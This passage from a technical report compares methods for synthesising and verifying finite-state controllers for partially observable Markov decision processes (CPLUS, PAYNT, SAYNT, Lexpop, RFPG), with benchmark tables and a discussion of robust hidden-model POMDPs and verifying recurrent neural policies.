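CPLUS does better than PAYNT when the controller needs a lot of memory. In the third hallway, the robot has to go right 50 times before it turns, and CPLUS found a controller with 53 nodes. PAYNT's search becomes infeasible long before that size. CPLUS can handle a goal only if the agent has to reach it within a fixed number of steps, so it solved a slightly harder version of the hallway problems, with a limit of 100 steps.

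When a small controller is enough, PAYNT is far faster than CPLUS and produces a simpler controller. It needed five nodes for the short hallway, while CPLUS used at least 24. On Refuel and Rocks, PAYNT found memoryless controllers almost instantly.

Storm alone exceeded the threshold on every model in the table, including the last card game, and was usually faster than CPLUS, so the table doesn't show that CPLUS beats belief-based planning. But Storm's policies can be much larger. For the duplicate-card game with four cards, Storm explored 2,526 beliefs, and CPLUS used the resulting policy to learn a controller with 108 nodes.

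Storm failed on a different set of problems, 20 random grids where a robot must avoid holes forever but can't tell the safe cells apart. It explored millions of beliefs on each grid size but found no policy with any guaranteed chance of staying safe, because its cut-off policies couldn't ensure safety beyond the frontier. PAYNT found memoryless controllers that exceeded a threshold of 0.5 on 19 of the 20 grids, each in about a hundredth of a second. CPLUS did so on only eight, and on none of the largest, though it met a threshold of 0.2 on all of them.

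CPLUS also has trouble with models that have many observations, as PAYNT did on Rocks 12. Each additional observation adds a column to the table from which CPLUS builds its controller and gives every node another possible continuation. The larger versions of the card games have only 12 to 14 observations, so CPLUS probably fails with five duplicate cards partly because of how much the player has to remember.

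## Lexpop: training a neural policy, then extracting and checking a controller

Large numbers of observations slow down both PAYNT and CPLUS, and SAYNT has more beliefs to explore as a model grows. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced Lexpop in May 2026. Lexpop trains a neural network to act in a simulation of the POMDP, builds a small controller that imitates the network, and uses a model checker to compute exactly how well that controller performs. This avoids searching through controllers or beliefs. The largest model tested has 520,000 states, about 30 times as many as the largest SAYNT model above.

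In Hudák's earlier experiments, a trained agent only gave PAYNT hints about where to search. In Lexpop, the agent's own behaviour becomes the controller.

### Training in simulation

The network is recurrent, so it keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it after every observation. The hidden state serves as memory, like the nodes of an FSC, but it can take infinitely many values. The network therefore doesn't induce a finite Markov chain that a model checker could solve, and its performance has to be estimated from test runs.

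Lexpop trains the network with PPO on 256 simulated copies of the environment at once. Storm was too slow as a simulator, so Lexpop uses it only to read the model and simulates the model with faster code. Training runs for 4,000 rounds of 32 steps per copy, or about 33 million steps in total, and takes roughly 23 minutes.

The agent's rewards differ from the specification. When the aim is to reach a goal, the agent receives 40 points for reaching it and no penalty for failing, because penalties usually made the policies too cautious. Rewards also lose 0.5 per cent of their value with each step, so success after 100 steps is worth about 61 per cent as much as immediate success, although the specification values both equally. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues also tried rates of 1 per cent, which changed the best policy too much, and 0.1 per cent, which made learning unstable.

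Some actions are unavailable in some states. If the agent picks an unavailable action, the simulator takes a random available one instead, without telling the agent. This limits what the agent can learn, but removing the unavailable actions from its choices sometimes made learning collapse.

None of these adjustments affects the final check, which uses the original specification.

### From hidden states to memory nodes

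After training, Lexpop records about a million steps of the network's behaviour as sequences of observations and actions. It then uses one of two methods to build a controller from these records.

One is Alergia, an algorithm that learns automata from examples. It arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, where sequences that begin the same way share a branch. It then merges points in the tree from which the agent behaves similarly, and the merged points become memory nodes.

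Suppose the network has learned to solve the slippery maze with traps from the start of this report. An agent that has seen only passages keeps going north, whether it has slipped once or five times, so Alergia can merge all these histories into one node. After the junction, the agent goes south in a passage, so Alergia keeps a second node. Since the records are only a sample, Alergia uses a statistical test to decide whether two histories really lead to different behaviour.

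With unlimited data, Alergia would recover the exact controller behind the network's behaviour, if one exists. In practice, the user can't easily control the size of the extracted controller or how long the extraction takes.

The Lexpop team developed the other method, a self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network (SIG). SIG is a second neural network that learns to predict the recorded actions, but its memory has to pass through a fixed number of nodes. At each step, it scores every node, and the scores determine the probability of moving to each one.

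Choosing a single node is an abrupt step, which makes it hard to train the network by small adjustments. During training, SIG therefore uses a blend of nodes:

y = Softmax((p + g) / τ)

Here p is the list of scores, g is random noise, and τ is a temperature that falls during training. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. With two nodes whose noisy scores are 1.0 and 0.5, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so the blend is almost entirely the first node.

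Lexpop writes out the controller by feeding SIG every combination of memory node and observation and recording the probabilities for the next action and node. For the maze, with five observations and two nodes, this takes ten queries.

The result is a randomised controller. If γ(a | n, z) is the probability of action a in node n on observation z, and δ(n′ | n, z) the probability of moving to node n′, the induced Markov chain has the transition probabilities

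P((s, n) → (s′, n′)) = δ(n′ | n, z) · Σ γ(a | n, z) · P(s′ | s, a)

where z = O(s) and the sum runs over the actions. Storm solves this chain to find the controller's exact value. With three nodes, the chain for the largest model has at most 1.6 million states.

### Lexpop against SAYNT

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT on seven models. SAYNT had 30 minutes for each model, about as long as Lexpop took to train a network and extract a controller. They ran SAYNT once, since it always gives the same result, and Lexpop ten times, averaging the middle half of the results. Higher values in the table are better, and the values for the last three models are probabilities of reaching a goal.

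| Model | States | Observations | SAYNT | Neural policy, estimated | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 10 | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| Rocks 16 | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.9 | −48.2 | −51.5 | −48.7 |
| Network 3-8-20 | 17,000 | 2,200 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| Network 5-10-8 | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.1 | −12.6 | −13.8 | −12.7 |
| Intercept 16 | 130,000 | 21,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
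| Evade 17 | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone 2-8-1 | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Lexpop clearly beat SAYNT on the five largest models. On the three largest, SAYNT mostly relied on a memoryless policy that it found early and couldn't improve, because there were too many beliefs to explore and too many controllers to search. On Network 3-8-20, Lexpop's controller also has a lower cost than the 10.0 that SAYNT reached in its own team's experiments.

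SAYNT still did much better on Rocks 16, where the cost of Lexpop's best controller was about a third higher. Belief exploration had also done better than PAYNT on the smaller Rocks 12. On Maze 10, the difference between SAYNT and Lexpop wasn't statistically significant. The neural policy seemed better than SAYNT's controller there, but the controller extracted from it didn't keep that advantage.

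Extraction usually reduced performance only slightly. The SIG controllers were between 1 and 5 per cent worse than the estimates for the networks they imitated, and the Alergia controllers were up to 10 per cent worse. SIG was limited to three nodes on all seven models, while Alergia used between 4 and 20. The extra nodes made model checking up to six times slower.

A controller with only three nodes can still be very large. On Evade 17, it needs action probabilities for up to 474,000 combinations of node and observation, far too many for a person to inspect. Many of these observations must be rare or absent in the million recorded steps, so SIG has to estimate their action probabilities from similar observations. The model checker includes every observation the agent can reach, so a bad estimate lowers the computed value.

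The comparison leaves out other belief-based solvers. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues tried the heuristic search solver that keeps upper and lower bounds, but it couldn't handle their large models, which were about a hundred times the size of the models it was originally tested on.

### One controller for many models

All the values in the table depend on the model being correct. A designer may be unsure which of several models is right, and a controller that does well in one may fail in another. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, describe this problem as a hidden-model POMDP, which is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transitions or rewards. The agent doesn't know which POMDP it is in, and the POMDP stays the same throughout a run. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues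 (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study the same problem under another name and give the example of experts who disagree about how to model a system.

The aim is to find the controller with the best robust value, which is its value in the worst model of the set:

J(controller) = min over i of V(controller, model i)

In an example by Galesloot and colleagues, an agent has to cross a small grid with an obstacle in one of three rows. The agent can detect only whether the obstacle is in its current row, and wind sometimes pushes the agent south. A controller designed for one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once on average in one of the other positions. A two-node controller uses its memory to infer the obstacle's position, and has at most a 2 per cent chance of hitting it in any position.

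*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes that a good average over all models can conceal poor behaviour in one of them. This is a drawback of the alternative approach, which treats the choice of model as part of the hidden state and maximises that average. Suppose one controller succeeds with probability 0.99 in nine models and never in the tenth, while another succeeds with probability 0.85 in all ten. The first has the higher average, 0.89, but always fails if the tenth model is the real one.

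AIhub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) describes the robust value as a guaranteed lower bound on performance in the true model if that model is in the set.

### Finding the worst model

There may be thousands of models, so Galesloot and colleagues use PAYNT to compute the controller's robust value without checking every model individually. PAYNT's holes usually represent the controller's choices, but here the controller is fixed and the holes describe the environment, such as the positions of the obstacles.

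Most moves have the same effect in many of the models. In the three-row example, the agent's first move has the same result wherever the obstacle is, so PAYNT needs to represent it only once. PAYNT then searches for the combination of environment choices that is worst for the controller, without building each model separately.

The RFPG solver repeatedly uses PAYNT to find the model in which the current controller performs worst, then makes ten small adjustments to the controller's probabilities to improve its value in that model. These adjustments can make the controller worse in other models, so RFPG keeps the best controller it has found so far.

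They tested RFPG on an eight-by-eight grid with five obstacles and about 12,000 possible layouts. A controller optimised for one layout scored −24 there but −431 in the worst layout. RFPG's controller scored −206 in its worst layout. On a power-management problem with 131,000 models, the best alternative, which ran SAYNT on an average of ten models, reached 64 per cent of RFPG's value. But on a network problem with 140 models, that simpler approach did slightly better than RFPG.

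Lexpop extends its own method in a similar way:

1. Train the neural policy on a few randomly chosen models.
2. Extract a controller.
3. Use PAYNT to compute the controller's robust value and find its worst model.
4. Add that model to the training set, continue training the same network, and extract again.

The newest model gets the most simulated copies in training, and each older one gets 40 per cent as many as the one added after it. With three models in the set, for example, the 256 copies split into about 164, 66 and 26. After six more additions, a model's share falls below one copy, so the network could get worse at handling it. But PAYNT checks the whole set in every round, so it can find that model again if it becomes the worst.

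### Results against RFPG

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues gave RFPG and Lexpop an hour per problem and ran each ten times. The table shows the average robust value from the middle half of the runs. As before, higher values are better.

| Problem | Models in the set | States in the largest | RFPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299.2 | 290.2 | 294.7 |
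| Obstacles 8-5 | 12,000 | 380 | −205 | −226 | −218 |
| Network | 140 | 4,000 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | −174 | −161 | −163 |
| Drone 2-6-1 | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Larger Avoid | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228 | −173 | −171 |
| Moving obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,114 | −159 | −87 |

The number of states is a better predictor of which method does better than the number of models. RFPG did better on the two problems with fewer than 400 states, even though they have thousands of models. RFPG computes each adjustment from the entire state space, which is precise but slow on large models. Lexpop learns from simulated runs, so it doesn't have to process every state at each training step.

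The two widest gaps, on Drone and Moving obstacles, partly reflect a restriction on RFPG. It couldn't finish even one round with memory on those problems, so the comparison had to limit it to memoryless controllers. On the smaller Avoid problem, the methods were close, and RFPG's best run slightly beat Lexpop's. The tests also left out the power-management problem, on which RFPG had its clearest advantage over the older methods.

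When Lexpop chose new models at random instead of choosing the worst ones on the Drone problem, training became unstable and the extracted controllers did much worse in the worst case.

Extraction is also harder when a controller must work across many models, because it needs memory to track both where it is and which model it might be in. On the larger Avoid problem, the gap between the network and its controller widened as the network improved. To find out why, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues trained a version of SIG without the limit on memory nodes. This version matched the original network, so the gap came from the limited memory and not from a failure to imitate the network's actions.

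A controller with a good robust value can still be unsafe. The Drone controller fails to reach its goal in about 41 per cent of runs in the worst model. In the grid with five obstacles, if a collision subtracts 100 points as in the three-row example, even RFPG's score of −205 could reflect about two collisions per run.

### When a controller fails the check

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes methods that check a finished policy from shields, which intervene while the agent runs. Lexpop checks a finished policy, and nothing stops the agent from entering bad states during training. This is harmless in a simulator, but the same training on a real robot could cause accidents that a shield would prevent.

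The check covers only the property the user specifies. The SIG controller's value of 0.84 on Evade 17 does not determine the probability of capture, and neither does the value of PAYNT's controller on the smaller Evade grid.

If that probability is too high, Lexpop has no built-in way to reduce it. The user can change the rewards, allow more memory or train again, but the next controller isn't guaranteed to pass. The version for hidden-model POMDPs uses the result of each check in further training to improve the worst case, but it doesn't enforce a limit on risk. PAYNT can enforce such a limit during its search.

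An older method does try to repair the controller. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) also extract a controller from a recurrent network and check it. If the controller fails the check, they look at its decisions in the states that contribute to the failure. Nearly random decisions suggest that the network needs more training, so they train it on examples that start from those states. If the decisions are definite but wrong, they give the controller more memory.

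In the paper's example, three states look alike to the agent, which has to reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A memoryless controller that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. Because its choice is deterministic, the method adds a memory node. The new controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement.

Their training examples come from a policy that has access to the full state. These examples are easy to produce, but they never show how to gather information, a limitation shared by the full-state policies that guide PAYNT. The repair loop also isn't guaranteed to succeed.

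The method found a nine-node controller for a navigation problem with 160,000 states. The controller had a 0.98 probability of reaching its target without hitting an obstacle. Finding it took over two hours, but the one conventional solver that supported the problem ran out of memory on much smaller versions. Carr, Jansen and Topcu state that their results are within 2 per cent of the optimum. This is roughly true for their smallest models, but on a 23-state maze their controller took 13.3 steps, while one found by a conventional solver took 12.0. On an eleven-state maze, that solver took 0.3 seconds and their method took 80.

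The Lexpop team couldn't get a later version of this method to run, so there is no direct comparison.

### Shielded training doesn't make the extracted controller safe

A designer could train the neural policy behind a shield and then extract a controller from it. But the controller would only imitate the shielded agent, and a small imitation error can break a guarantee that allows no risk.

SIG is especially prone to this. Softmax never gives an action zero probability, so unless the designer removes the blocked actions, the controller will sometimes take them. If it takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps, it has a 9.5 per cent chance of doing so during the run, even though it agrees with the shielded agent almost all the time. Alergia can assign zero probability to actions that never appear in the records, but it may also merge two histories that call for different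 actions, and so allow an action where the shield would have blocked it.

The model checker would reveal either error if the user asks for the probability of entering a bad state. Keeping the shield active after extraction would prevent the unsafe actions, but the agent would then have to track its belief support as well as its memory node.

### Checking the network directly

Lexpop's guarantee applies only to the extracted controller. If a designer deploys the original network because it performs slightly better, the exact value computed for the controller does not apply to that network.

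Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examine the network itself. For a given observation, such as an obstacle straight ahead, they ask what share of the hidden states the agent could really be in would lead to an undesired action. They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

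Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates this risk instead. It trains a classifier to recognise hidden states that can arise during real runs, samples from those states, and counts how often the network chooses the undesired action. The user sets the margin of error and the confidence level. Because the result is an estimate, it can't show that the risk is exactly zero. RNN-ProVe also examines one decision at a time, and Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy that looks sound at every step may still fail over a long run as errors build up. Lexpop's check covers complete runs of any length.

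Marzari and Marchesini object that extracting a finite controller becomes infeasible for large networks, because the number of possible nodes grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. Their objection applies to methods that round each part of the hidden state separately. Carr, Jansen and Topcu round each of a chosen number of values to −1, 0 or 1, so three values allow 27 nodes and ten allow 59,049. SIG avoids this growth because the user sets the number of nodes directly, but the controller may then have too little memory, as on the larger Avoid problem.
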